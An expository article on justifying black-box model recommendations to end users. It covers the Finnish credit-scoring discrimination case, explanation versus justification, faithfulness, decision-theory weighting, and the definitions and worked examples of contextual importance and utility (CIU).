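# Justifying the recommendations of black-box models to end users

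## What it means to justify a model's output to the person it affects

Statistical models fitted to past data now help decide who gets a loan, which job applicants get an interview, and which film or treatment a person hears about first. Many of these models predict well, but their outputs come without reasons. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that tries to supply them. Some XAI methods work entirely from outside the model. A researcher feeds it inputs, observes the outputs, and uses both to develop an explanation for the person affected.

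### A refused loan

In July 2015 a Finnish man in his thirties tried to buy building materials online on credit, and the credit company Svea Ekonomi turned him down. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination*, when he asked the company to justify the refusal, it first replied that its decision required no justification, and then that it had relied on an outside scoring service. The man had no payment defaults on record, and the company had not looked at his income. The service had scored him on his place of residence, gender, age and mother tongue, giving each group points based on how common bad credit records were in that group. He would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. In 2018 Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal prohibited the practice and set a conditional fine of 100,000 euros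 to enforce the ban.

The applicant wanted to know why the company had refused him in particular, and presumably whether he could do anything about it. A developer at the scoring service would want an explanation for other purposes. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) lists debugging, choosing inputs and improving the training data among them. An auditor cares about all the applicants. Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA, has told banks that they may use inputs such as gender only where the law provides a justification, so an auditor would start by asking whether gender went into the score at all. One document is unlikely to satisfy all these people. Martens and colleagues point out that the detail that helps a developer may overwhelm a customer, and a version simple enough for the customer may not be enough for the regulator.

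### The basic terms

The Finnish scoring method was probably simple enough for its makers to understand, but it was a black box to the applicant. A black-box model is a system whose outputs one can observe for any chosen input, but whose internal workings are unreadable or unavailable. *Explainable AI Without Interpretable Model* (Främling, 2020) describes it mathematically as a function *f* that turns inputs *x* into outputs *y* = *f*(*x*). A neural network is a black box even to the people who trained it, because it contains too many fitted numbers for anyone to analyse.

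Each input is a feature, so gender and mother tongue were two features of the Finnish score. A particular set of feature values (male, thirties, Finnish-speaking, rural) is an instance, which Främling also calls the context. The end user is the person who receives the output or bears its effects, and nobody should assume they know any machine learning.

An outcome explanation, often called "local" in the literature, accounts for one output for one instance, for example that a man fell short because of four facts about him. A "global" explanation describes the model's general behaviour, for example that it gives men fewer points than women. A refused applicant mostly needs a local explanation, though in the Finnish case a local explanation quickly raised a question about the whole model.

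Model-agnostic explanation methods work with any model because they need only its inputs and outputs. One such test would be rerunning the Finnish score with "woman" in place of "man" and seeing the refusal turn into an approval. The applicant would not need to know how the service computes the points, but he would need permission to rerun the score, which he did not have. The Non-Discrimination Ombudsman who took up his complaint needed more than a year to investigate.

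Many methods explain a black box through a surrogate, which is a simple, readable model such as a short list of rules or a weighted sum. The researcher fits the surrogate to imitate the black box, either everywhere or near one instance, and the explanation then describes the surrogate. Främling doubts that the surrogate necessarily corresponds to the black box, and a mismatch can mislead people. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, found that experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust a bail model that used race and gender when they saw a surrogate that left both out.

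*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. The definition is easy to agree on, but tests of faithfulness can give conflicting results. One common test keeps only the features that the explanation names and checks whether the output stays the same. Another removes those features and checks whether the output changes. Suppose a model refuses anyone with either a recent default or very high debts, and an applicant has both. An explanation that names only the default passes the first test, because the default alone still leads to a refusal, but fails the second, because the debts lead to a refusal without it. The paper shows that these two tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Each can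 also disagree in this way with a third test, which compares the changes in output that an explanation predicts with the changes that occur. The paper concludes that a general requirement of faithfulness leaves open choices that someone has to defend for the use at hand.

### Explaining, justifying and convincing

Explaining an output means saying how it came about, while justifying it means saying why it is reasonable, or good for the person it affects. In the Finnish case, the tribunal had an accurate explanation of the refusal, and that explanation showed why the refusal could not be justified.

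The lender did offer economic reasons as a justification, according to the ombudsman's summary on the site of Equinet, the European network of equality bodies. The ombudsman grants that statistical methods are often quick and inexpensive. But these reasons only defend having a scoring system, and the applicant had asked about his own case. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes justification, which concerns the use of the model as a whole for everyone it may be used to assess, from recourse (what a person could do to get a better result) and contestability (the grounds for challenging a result), which concern a single decision. The burden of justifying the model falls on developers and decision-makers, because ordinary people lack the statistical training to check whether it is reliable.

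Writers also disagree about whether a justification has to contain an explanation. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), which takes its terms from law, treats an explanation as identifying the main factors behind a decision, and a justification as adding why the decision is right and just. On that view, a bank that misreports the factors has not justified its decision. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) allows a justification to show that a decision is good without describing how it was made. This looser sense may be enough for a film recommendation, because if the film suits the viewer, it matters little that the system picked it for reasons other than those given. It seems too weak for someone refused a loan, who can only correct or contest the grounds the lender actually used.

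The word "why" is also ambiguous. Martens and colleagues distinguish asking why the system denied someone credit, which is a question about the model, from asking why that person is not creditworthy, which is a question about the world. A model can predict well from proxies, features that merely accompany the real causes, so even a perfectly faithful explanation of the denial may not explain why the person is not creditworthy.

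Real explanations tend to include justification and advice as well. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) contains a letter that a language model wrote to a refused applicant from a German credit dataset. The applicant learns that the assessment put the credit risk at 70%, against a threshold of 25%, and that the strongest factor was the length of the loan, which was 48 months when approved applicants averaged around 18. These details are explanation, the remark that longer loans increase the perceived risk of default is justification, and the suggestion to ask for a smaller sum is advice. The letter is clear and considerate, but it gives the applicant no way to check that the loan's length really was the strongest factor.

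An explanation can convince a reader without being faithful to the model, because the reader sees and judges only the text. Miller surveyed more than 250 social science publications on explanation and reports that people do not always find the most likely explanation the best. Simplicity and agreement with what they already believe count for a great deal. The designer of an explanation system can end up optimising for these qualities. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives the example of a separate text generator trained on explanations written by people. It learns what a convincing reason looks like, but nothing in its training ties that reason to the model's decision. The paper calls convincingness "plausibility" and argues that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two studies from 2026 in which people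 often found language models' explanations of their own answers persuasive even when the answers were wrong.

An explanation can be faithful to the model and still be an inadequate justification. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that tells a woman she would have been approved with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a much smaller loan request. This is true of the model, but the bank doesn't tell her that she would also have been approved if she were a man.

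### From MYCIN to "explainable AI"

People wanted programs to give reasons long before today's models. MYCIN, a program of the 1970s, used hand-written if-then rules to advise physicians on drugs for patients with bacterial infections. Edward Shortliffe added a debugging command that displayed the rule the program was working on, in the programming language LISP. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter of the 1984 book on MYCIN, the team then realised that the same rule in English would partly justify the program's questions to a physician. Another chapter, *Methods for Generating Explanations* by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives the motive, which is that both experts and non-experts are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions. Explanation for users therefore began as a by-product of explanation for programmers, and this pattern has persisted.

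Reciting rules was a poor justification because it showed a physician which rule had led to a conclusion, but not why the rule was a good one. Builders of these programs, called expert systems, therefore began to add arguments for particular decisions. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of this literature, notes that researchers credited such justifications with improving adoption. It also warns that justification can turn into persuasion.

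The neural networks that followed had no explicit rules. In the 1990s researchers tried to extract from a trained network a set of if-then rules that reproduced its behaviour, an early form of surrogate model. Anjomshoae, Främling and Najjar (2020), in *Explanations of Black-Box Model Predictions by Contextual Importance and Utility*, object that the number of rules tends to grow extremely high, and that the user still gets only the rules that apply to the current inputs.

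Kary Främling proposed contextual importance and utility (CIU) in his work of 1992 to 1996, which ended in a doctoral thesis. The problem was where to put a waste disposal site in the Rhône-Alpes region of France, with 15 criteria and over 3,000 possible locations. Established decision methods required experts, politicians and other interested parties to agree on parameters such as the weight of each criterion, and critics could always call the result subjective. A neural network could avoid this dispute by learning the preferences from data on existing sites, but the people living beside the chosen site would want to know why it was chosen. Främling's method uses the network's inputs and outputs directly to work out how much each criterion mattered for that particular site (contextual importance) and how favourable its value was (contextual utility).

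Anjomshoae and colleagues describe the thesis as presumably one of the earliest studies to address justifying specific recommendations to end users. Umeå University's *XAI* page, which presents Främling's research group, makes a similar claim. Both claims come from Främling's own circle, but the date of the thesis makes them plausible.

The name "explainable AI" caught on two decades later, around a funding programme that DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, announced in 2016. LIME, a method that explains a single prediction by fitting a linear surrogate around it, appeared the same year, and many papers followed. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, argued that most researchers were building explanations for themselves rather than for the intended users. They called this "inmates running the asylum", after a book about programmers who design software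 to suit programmers. As evidence, they quickly scanned the 23 articles on a workshop's reading list, a check they admitted was only illustrative. Of the 17 articles they judged to be on topic, they counted four that cited relevant social science and only one that built a model on it.

In a later and much larger count, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. The search identified only 128 of them, or 0.7%, as having tested an explanation on people. The true share must be somewhat higher, since the search relied on particular phrases in titles and abstracts and would have missed user studies described in other words. Suh and colleagues note that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%. Some of the tests were also rather weak, such as a yes-or-no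 question about whether participants thought the system was explainable.

### What a user may ask

One way to design explanations for users is to start from their questions. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, compiled a bank of questions that existing methods could address and tried it out in interviews with 20 design practitioners at IBM. Besides "how", "why", "why not" and "what if", it includes "how to be that" (what would have to change to get a different result) and "how to still be this" (what could change without losing the present one). The question limits which methods are suitable. A list of feature contributions, for instance, addresses "why" but doesn't directly answer "how to be that".

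A person facing a decision or a recommendation has four main questions, and the Finnish applicant could have asked all of them.

- "Why this?" He had lost points for his gender, age, mother tongue and place of residence.
- "Why not that?" Miller argues that every why-question has a contrast hidden in it: people ask why one thing happened instead of another. Compared with a woman whose other details matched his, the whole answer is his gender. Compared with a Swedish speaker, it is his language.
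- "What mattered most?" People seldom want the complete list of causes and usually settle for one or two. Here gender and mother tongue were each enough to tip the decision, so an explainer could reasonably put either first.
- "What could I change?" Of the four features, only his place of residence was in his power, and nobody moves house to buy building materials. An honest answer would have been close to "nothing", which is useful to know, because it points towards a complaint and away from self-improvement.

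People also ask questions outside this list. In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) let 24 lay people question a researcher about one of two systems before deciding whether it should be adopted. One system predicted employment prospects, and the other was a health-monitoring wristband for the elderly. The participants were recruited through a job agency and an apartment complex inhabited mainly by retirees. Those who saw little risk asked how the system worked, while those who saw a high risk wanted to know what the people deploying it intended. Changing the system's inputs and watching its outputs can't reveal those intentions.

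## Importance and utility in decision theory

A full answer to "what mattered most?" needs two numbers for each feature, one for how much the feature could matter and one for how good or bad the person's value for it was. Decision theory, the study of rational choice, has kept these quantities separate for decades, calling the first importance (or weight) and the second utility. Multi-attribute utility theory (MAUT) is the branch that deals with options with several attributes, such as the rent and location of a flat. Främling took the two measures of CIU from MAUT.

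### From preferences to numbers

Utility theory starts from a person's preferences and asks when numbers can represent them. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that they can if the person's preferences among gambles meet four axioms:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two gambles.
- Transitivity: anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
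- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged.

Someone who meets all four conditions acts as if maximising expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

Continuity also gives a way to measure utility. Suppose the worst of three flats has utility 0 and the best has utility 1. If a tenant is indifferent between getting the middle flat for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best flat and a 30% chance of the worst, the middle flat has utility 0.7.

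With many attributes this becomes laborious, because ten attributes with five levels each already make almost ten million combinations. MAUT offers a shortcut, which is to score each attribute separately and add up the scores:

*u*(*x*) = Σ *k*ᵢ *u*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ)

Here *x*ᵢ is the option's value on attribute *i*, and *u*ᵢ turns that value into a utility between 0 (worst) and 1 (best). The weights *k*ᵢ are positive and sum to 1, so the total also lies between 0 and 1.

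Patil and Främling (2023), in *Context, Utility and Influence of an Explanation*, apply the formula to two job offers, with a weight of 60% on salary and 40% on commuting time. A salary of $80,000 scores 0.8 and one of $60,000 scores 0.5, while a 30-minute commute scores 0.5 and a 60-minute commute 0.3. The better-paid job with the longer commute then gets 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60, and the other job gets 0.50. (The paper itself arrives at 0.68 for the first job, because it plugs in the score for the short commute.)

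### When adding up is allowed

The weighted sum is only correct for people whose preferences satisfy additive independence. *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus and Grove, 1995) defines this condition in terms of gambles. Attributes are additively independent if the person is indifferent between any two gambles that give each value of each attribute the same probability, even if the gambles differ in which values occur together. The utility function is a sum with one term per attribute if and only if this condition holds.

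Ordinary preferences often violate this condition. In one gamble, a coin toss decides whether a person gets both a concert ticket and a free evening or neither. In another, it decides which one of the two she gets. Each gamble gives her a one-half chance of the ticket and a one-half chance of the free evening, but she will surely take the first, since a ticket is of little use to someone who has to work. If the items were an umbrella and a raincoat, she would probably prefer the second gamble.

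Bacchus and Grove describe a similar preference about health and wealth, with a utility of 5 for having both, 2 for health alone, 1 for wealth alone and 0 for neither. A gamble that makes all four combinations equally likely has an expected utility of 2. A gamble with even odds of both or neither has an expected utility of 2.5, although the chances of health and of wealth are one half each in both gambles. No weighted sum can reproduce these utilities, because wealth adds 3 for a healthy person and only 1 for a sick one.

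Attributes are mutually preferentially independent if, for every group of attributes, a person's preferences within the group stay the same whatever values the remaining attributes have. This condition concerns outcomes that are known for sure, unlike additive independence, which is easily confused with it but concerns gambles. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, explain that with three or more attributes, an additive formula can rank options correctly if and only if this condition holds. The condition guarantees only the ranking, so the difference between two scores need not reflect how much better one option is.

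In their example, a person values a life by multiplying its quality, the square root of its length in years, and a function of consumption. Trade-offs between any two of these don't depend on the third, so mutual preferential independence holds, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum that ranks lives in the same order. But if the consumption factor is 1, raising quality from 0.2 to 1 adds 1.6 to the value of a four-year life and 4 to the value of a 25-year life. This violates a further condition, difference independence, which requires an improvement on one attribute to add the same value whatever the other attributes are.

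Asked for the midpoint between a quality of 0.2 and a quality of 1, this person would naturally say 0.6, but the additive formula requires about 0.45. An analyst who adds up such natural answers may rank options wrongly. Smith and Dyer think most practitioners score attributes one at a time in this way, and so assume difference independence without mentioning it. They wrote their paper as an argument between themselves, and at the end Smith, a professor of decision science, admits that he had not appreciated the point.

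### Credits, grades and class averages

Främling (2023), in *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI*, illustrates the formula with a student's average grade. The credits for a course are its importance, and the grade, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, is its utility. Suppose a student has taken three courses:

| Course | Credits | Importance | Grade (utility) | Class average | Influence |
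|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.95 | −0.025 |
| History | 5 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.050 |
| Physics | 5 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

Her average is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.70, or 8.2 on a scale from 4 to 10. This calculation doesn't use the last two columns. Influence is a signed number that measures how far a course pushed the result above or below a reference level, and Främling points out that there is no reference level until someone chooses a group of students to compare with. The influence of a course is then its importance times the student's grade minus the group's average, with the subtraction done first.

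Mathematics is the most important course and the student's best, but its influence is negative because her classmates did even better in it. Comparing her with an earlier class that averaged 0.80 in mathematics changes its influence to +0.05, although nothing about her has changed.

If she wants to raise her average, she can use importance and utility to work out that a perfect grade would add 0.15 in physics, 0.10 in history and only 0.05 in mathematics. The influences would mislead her into working on mathematics, because it is the only subject with a negative influence. If she wants to know why her average is higher than the class's 0.675, she needs the influences, which add up to the difference. Shapley values, a popular way of explaining predictions, are influences in this sense.

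The terms vary, even across Främling's papers. Patil and Främling use "influence" for how much a change in an attribute would affect the decision, which is close to what Främling elsewhere calls "importance".

### Why a weight needs a range

Credits can serve as importance because every course has the same range of grades. Most attributes have no common range, so their weights mean nothing until someone states the ranges. In the formula, an option with the best value on attribute *i* and the worst on all the others has utility *k*ᵢ, because every other term is zero. Changing what counts as best or worst therefore changes the weight.

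The classic way of finding weights comes from Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa. Their 1976 book was the first complete account of decision analysis with multiple criteria, according to the British government manual *Multi-criteria analysis*. Suppose a tenant is looking at flats with monthly rents from 600 to 1,400 euros and commutes from 10 to 50 minutes. The analyst asks how far the rent would have to fall from 1,400 euros to please her as much as cutting the commute from 50 minutes to 10. She says to 1,000 euros, which is halfway down the range, so the commute gets half the weight of rent. In effect, she would pay 10 euros a month for each minute saved. If the cheapest and most expensive flats left the market and the range of commutes stayed the same, rent would get less weight relative to the commute, even though her tastes hadn't changed.

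| | Rents of 600–1,400 euros | Rents of 900–1,100 euros |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the full range of rents | 800 euros | 200 euros |
| Value of the full range of commutes | 400 euros | 400 euros |
| Weight of rent | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Weight of commute | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The weight of rent has halved, although she cares about money as much as before. If she kept the old weights, she would act as if a minute were worth only 2.50 euros and choose a flat at 900 euros with a 40-minute commute over one at 1,000 euros with a 20-minute commute (0.75 against 0.58). By her own valuation the second flat is better, because it saves her 200 euros' worth of time for an extra 100 euros.

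Swing weighting is a quicker method based on the same idea. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), a supplement to the UK Treasury's rules for appraising policies, describes the steps. Participants give a weight of 100 to the criterion on which the difference, or swing, between the worst and best option matters most. They then weight every other criterion relative to this one, so a swing that matters half as much gets 50. According to the guide, nobody should derive weights from importance alone. A family buying a car will say that safety is very important, but if all the cars on its list are about equally safe, safety should get a low weight.

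People find it hard to adjust importance weights to the range of values being considered. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, tested three ways of asking for weights in two experiments. When people rated importance directly, their weights did not depend on the range. Weights from swing weighting and trade-off questions did change with the range, but less than the theory requires. People probably also forget the range when they are told about importance, so someone who learns that income was the most important feature may take this as generally true, when it depends on which incomes the explainer considered.

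Even careful questioning affects the weights people give. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, gave 336 people a choice between apartments and found that the weights depended on which attribute the questions compared the others with. Using both the most and the least important attributes for these comparisons reduced the bias. Biased weights can change a decision. In the Treasury guide's worked example, raising the largest weight from 50% to 60% and reducing two of the others swaps the first and second options.

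### Grouping criteria into a tree

A long list of weighted attributes is hard to assess and explain, so analysts group the attributes. For example, *Multi-criteria analysis* divides a car's benefits into safety, performance, comfort and so on, then divides safety into passive safety (protection in a crash) and active safety (avoiding a crash).

The analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, builds the whole decision around such a tree. It seems to have become the most popular method for decisions with several criteria, according to Främling's *Decision Theory Meets Explainable AI* (2020). In the simplest tree, described in Saaty's *How to make a decision*, the goal is at the top, the criteria are below it and the options are at the bottom. Larger problems have intermediate levels. In Saaty's *How to Make a Decision Scientifically*, the decision maker compares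 the elements of each level in pairs with respect to the element above them.

Suppose a buyer judges safety three times as important as comfort, and active safety twice as important as passive safety. Safety then gets a weight of 0.75 and comfort 0.25, and the 0.75 splits into 0.50 for active safety and 0.25 for passive safety. A salesperson can tell this buyer that a car did well on safety, and go into crash protection only if the buyer asks. With three or more elements, the comparisons may contradict each other. Someone might call safety twice as important as comfort, comfort twice as important as looks, and safety only three times as important as looks. Saaty's method allows some inconsistency and helps the decision maker reduce it.

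The pairwise question usually asks which criterion is more important and by how much, without mentioning any range. This is a weakness, because Fischer's participants answered this kind of question as if the range made no difference. Sun and colleagues note that AHP weights also have a different meaning. They represent each attribute's contribution to an option's overall value, whereas Keeney and Raiffa's weights measure how much of one attribute makes up for a loss on another. A tree is equally useful with either kind of weight.

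### What a learned model leaves out

In all these methods, someone supplies the weights and the utility functions. A learned model supplies only outputs, and Främling observes that a general model has no known weights. The model also doesn't determine which outputs are good, since a house seller wants a high predicted price and a buyer wants a low one.

A model is easier to query than a person. An explainer can change one input, record the output and repeat this thousands of times, without the errors that can arise when people anchor on an initial value or overlook the range of each attribute.

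The harder problem is that a single set of weights may not exist. The lender's model, for example, refuses anyone with a recent default or very high debts. If approval has a utility of 1 and refusal 0, removing the default raises the utility from 0 to 1 for an applicant with low debts but changes nothing for one with very high debts. As with health and wealth, no weighted sum fits, because any weight for "recent default" that was right for one applicant would be wrong for the other.

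In *Contextual Importance and Utility*, Främling (2022) therefore drops additive independence, arguing that most models worth explaining are non-linear and that their features tend to depend on each other. This reason is a little too broad. A non-linear model can still be a sum, because each *u*ᵢ may be a curve, and correlated features, such as age and income, are not a problem if the model adds their effects. A weighted sum fails when the effect of one feature on the output depends on the value of another, as in the lender's model. Främling lets both the importance of a feature and its utility function vary with the values of the other features, which is why the method is called "contextual".

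## Contextual importance and contextual utility, defined and computed

CIU measures a feature's importance and utility for one instance at a time because both depend on context. In Främling's examples, outdoor temperature matters a great deal to a person's comfort until she goes indoors, and 20°C is pleasant in a T-shirt but uncomfortable in winter clothes. The explainer changes one feature, keeps the others fixed, and records the output.

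Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant a 45% chance of approval. The explainer reruns the model with every income from the lowest to the highest and gets chances between 30% and 80%. Changing income alone can move the output across half of the scale from 0% to 100%, so income's contextual importance (CI) is 0.5. The current 45% is 15 points above the bottom of this 50-point range, so the contextual utility (CU) of the applicant's income is 15/50 = 0.3. If changing the loan's length only moves the chance between 40% and 50%, its CI is 0.1 and its CU is 0.5. Income then matters five times as much as the loan's length, and the applicant's value for income is also less favorable.

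### The two formulas

In the form that Främling gave them in 2022, the general definitions are:

CI = (*umax*(*i*) − *umin*(*i*)) / (*umax*(*I*) − *umin*(*I*))

CU = (*u* − *umin*(*i*)) / (*umax*(*i*) − *umin*(*i*))

Here *i* is the feature or set of features under study, and *u* is the utility of the current output. The values *umin*(*i*) and *umax*(*i*) are the lowest and highest utilities the explainer can reach by changing only *i*. The reference set *I* contains *i* and usually consists of all the features, in which case the denominator of CI is the whole range of the output. For the applicant's income, CI is (0.80 − 0.30) / (1 − 0) and CU is (0.45 − 0.30) / (0.80 − 0.30).

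The explainer tries every income to compute the CI of income, so two applicants who differ only in income get the same CI for income but usually different CUs. CU measures a position on the scale of outputs, so a CU of 0.3 doesn't mean that 30% of people earn less or that the income lies 30% of the way up its range. If the model's output barely changes for incomes above 30,000 euros, an income slightly above that can have a CU close to 1.

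### From outputs to utilities

Both formulas need utilities rather than raw outputs. If the output is a probability, Främling uses it directly as the utility. High utility then means that a value favours the class in question, which may be bad for the person. If the explainer chose the chance of refusal as the output, for example, a large debt would get a high CU. *Decision Theory Meets Explainable AI* gives an example with a small neural network, in which one feature has a CI of 0.50 for both classes but a CU of 0.93 for one class and 0.07 for the other. The two CUs always sum to 1 when there are two classes whose probabilities sum to 1. An explainer writing for a loan applicant should probably use the chance of approval, so that a high CU means the value helps the applicant.

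Predicted prices must be converted to utilities. Främling uses the Boston Housing data, in which home values run from 5,000 to 50,000 dollars. For a seller, utility rises linearly from 0 at 5,000 dollars to 1 at 50,000. For a buyer, it falls linearly from 1 to 0 over the same range, so a predicted price of 41,000 dollars has a utility of 0.8 for the seller and 0.2 for the buyer. If changing the number of rooms could bring this prediction anywhere between 23,000 and 50,000 dollars, the number of rooms has a CI of 27/45 = 0.6 for both, but its CU is 18/27 = 0.67 for the seller and 9/27 = 0.33 for the buyer.

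When utility is a straight-line function of the output, *u* = *Ay* + *b*, the difference between two utilities is *A* times the difference between the two outputs. *A* and *b* therefore cancel in both ratios, and the explainer can work directly with outputs. If *A* is negative, as for the buyer, the highest price has the lowest utility, so CU has to be measured from that price. The formula in Främling's earlier papers did not account for a negative *A* and would have given the buyer the same CU as the seller.

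Some outputs are best at intermediate values, such as the predicted blood sugar of a patient with diabetes, where very low and very high levels are both dangerous. A linear function can't represent the utility of such an output. The definitions still make sense if the explainer converts each output into a utility before finding the minimum and maximum, but Främling excludes these nonlinear utilities from his theory.

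### A non-linear example, line by line

Främling's standard example is the function *y* = (√*x*₁ + *x*₂²)/2, where both features run from 0 to 1. The output also runs from 0 to 1, so it can serve directly as the utility. For the instance *x*₁ = 0.1 and *x*₂ = 0.2, the output is (0.316 + 0.04)/2 = 0.178.

| | Changing *x*₁ (now 0.1) | Changing *x*₂ (now 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest output | (0 + 0.04)/2 = 0.020 | (0.316 + 0)/2 = 0.158 |
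| Highest output | (1 + 0.04)/2 = 0.520 | (0.316 + 1)/2 = 0.658 |
| CI | (0.520 − 0.020)/1 = 0.5 | (0.658 − 0.158)/1 = 0.5 |
| CU | (0.178 − 0.020)/0.5 = 0.316 | (0.178 − 0.158)/0.5 = 0.04 |

The two features are equally important. *x*₂ has the larger value but a much lower utility, because squaring shrinks numbers below 1 and taking the root enlarges them. In words, the output is low mainly because the value of *x*₂ is extremely bad.

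*Decision Theory Meets Explainable AI* contrasts this result with the slopes of the function, which measure how fast the output changes when a feature changes very slightly. The slope is 0.25/√*x*₁ = 0.79 for the first feature and *x*₂ = 0.2 for the second, so an explanation based on slopes would point to *x*₁ as the problem. Främling treats this as a failing of such methods, but it seems fairer to say that they measure something different. Raising each feature by 0.1 adds 0.065 to the output for *x*₁ and only 0.025 for *x*₂, while raising each to its maximum adds 0.342 for *x*₁ and 0.480 for *x*₂. Slopes are therefore more useful to someone who can change her circumstances only a little.

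### When the parts add up

In a linear model, *y* = *w*₀ + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ, moving a feature across its full range changes the output by its absolute weight times the length of the range, whatever values the other features have. Moving every feature from its worst end to its best changes the output by the sum of these amounts. CI is the feature's share of this sum, so it is the same for every instance. If all the features have the same range, CI is the feature's absolute weight divided by the sum of the absolute weights. Otherwise, CI also depends on the ranges, much as the weights in swing weighting do.

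Främling checked this on a linear function with weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. CI returned exactly these weights for each of 1,000 randomly selected instances, in all 50 repetitions.

In a linear model, CU is the position of the feature's value within its range, measured from the worse end. CI × CU is therefore how much the feature's value adds compared with its worst value, as a share of the output's range. These products add up to the utility of the output. With the four weights above and feature values of 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 1, the products are 0.36, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.10, which sum to the model's output of 0.65.

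The sum also works in the example that adds the root and square curves: 0.5 × 0.316 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.178.

The sum fails when features interact. A simple case is *y* = *x*₁ × *x*₂, with both features between 0 and 1. If both are 0.5, changing either one moves the output between 0 and 0.5, so each has a CI of 0.5 and a CU of 0.5. The CI × CU products sum to 0.5, but the output is 0.25. If both features are 1, the products sum to 2 and the output is 1.

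The gap can be large in real models too. Främling explains a prediction by a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, which gave an eight-year-old boy on the Titanic a 63.6% chance of survival. The CIs of his seven features sum to 1.97, and the products of CI and CU sum to 1.21, nearly twice the model's output of 0.636.

Främling accepts this because additive independence matters for ranking options, and CIU doesn't rank anything. The model has already produced its output, and the explainer only has to describe how that output depends on the features. Each CI can also be interpreted without the others. The boy's age has a CI of 0.64, so changing his age alone could move his chance of survival across 64% of the scale. Dividing all the CIs by their sum would make them total 1 but lose this meaning. Främling leaves open whether it is sometimes worth doing.

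The disadvantage is that people may mistake importance values for shares of a whole. Someone who sees 0.64 next to "age" could easily conclude that age accounts for 64% of the result, which is not what CI measures.

### Why CI lies between 0 and 1

The proof is short. Any combination of values that an explainer can reach by changing only the features in *i* is also within reach if she may change all of *I*, because she can leave the additional features where they are. The best output over *I* is therefore at least as good as the best over *i*, and the worst is at least as bad. This means that the range for *i* lies inside the range for *I*, and the ratio of their lengths can't exceed 1. The ratio can't be negative either, since the best output is never below the worst. (The range for *I* must be greater than zero, or the ratio has no value.)

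CU lies between 0 and 1 for a similar reason. The present value is one of the values the explainer tries, so the present output must lie within the range she finds. These bounds hold for any kind of model and any shape of utility function.

It does depend on using the true extremes in the denominator as well. *Contextual Importance and Utility in Python* (Främling, 2024) explains that, in practice, explainers rarely estimate these extremes for the full set of features. They assume a range from 0 to 1 for probabilities, and from the lowest to the highest output in the training data for quantities such as prices. A model's output can fall outside such a range. *Decision Theory Meets Explainable AI* reports CIs of 1.10 and 1.11 for all the features of an iris flower together, where the answer should be 1, and calls them close enough for an estimate from 1,000 random samples. But random sampling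 can only underestimate a range, by missing its extremes. The excess must therefore come from the neural network producing "probabilities" below 0 or above 1, which the paper names as the typical cause of such values.

The formulas also apply to sets of features. Adding a feature to a set never lowers the set's CI, by the same argument as in the proof, but the CI of a set is generally not the sum of its members' CIs. In another experiment with irises, Främling found CIs of 0.638 for petal length, 0.448 for petal width, and 0.903 for the two together.

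An explainer can also measure how much each feature matters within the pair by using the pair as the reference set. Petal length then has a CI of 0.638/0.903 = 0.71, and petal width has a CI of 0.448/0.903 = 0.50. Multiplying 0.71 by the pair's CI of 0.903 gives the original 0.638 (apart from rounding), because the pair's range cancels out. An explainer can therefore explain an output first by a few named groups of features, and then explain each group by its members.

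A set of features can matter even when none of them matters alone. For the applicant with both a recent default and very high debts, either of which is enough for a refusal, each feature has a CI of 0, but the two together have a CI of 1.

### Features that make no difference

CU is undefined when CI is 0. For the applicant with both problems, changing only the default always leads to a refusal, so the best and worst outputs are equal and the formula for CU becomes 0/0. This is appropriate, because no value is better than another if they all lead to the same output.

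Främling marked such cases as "NaN" (not a number) in 2022, but a year later reported a CI and a CU of 0 for race in a table about a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Read literally, the CU of 0 means that the person had the worst possible race for a high prediction, when race had made no difference to the prediction. An explanation should leave out CU whenever CI is 0.

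A CU with a very small CI deserves little attention. If a feature can only move a probability between 0.450 and 0.451, the applicant may well have the worst possible value for it, but no one should present this to her as important.

### Is CIU faithful by construction?

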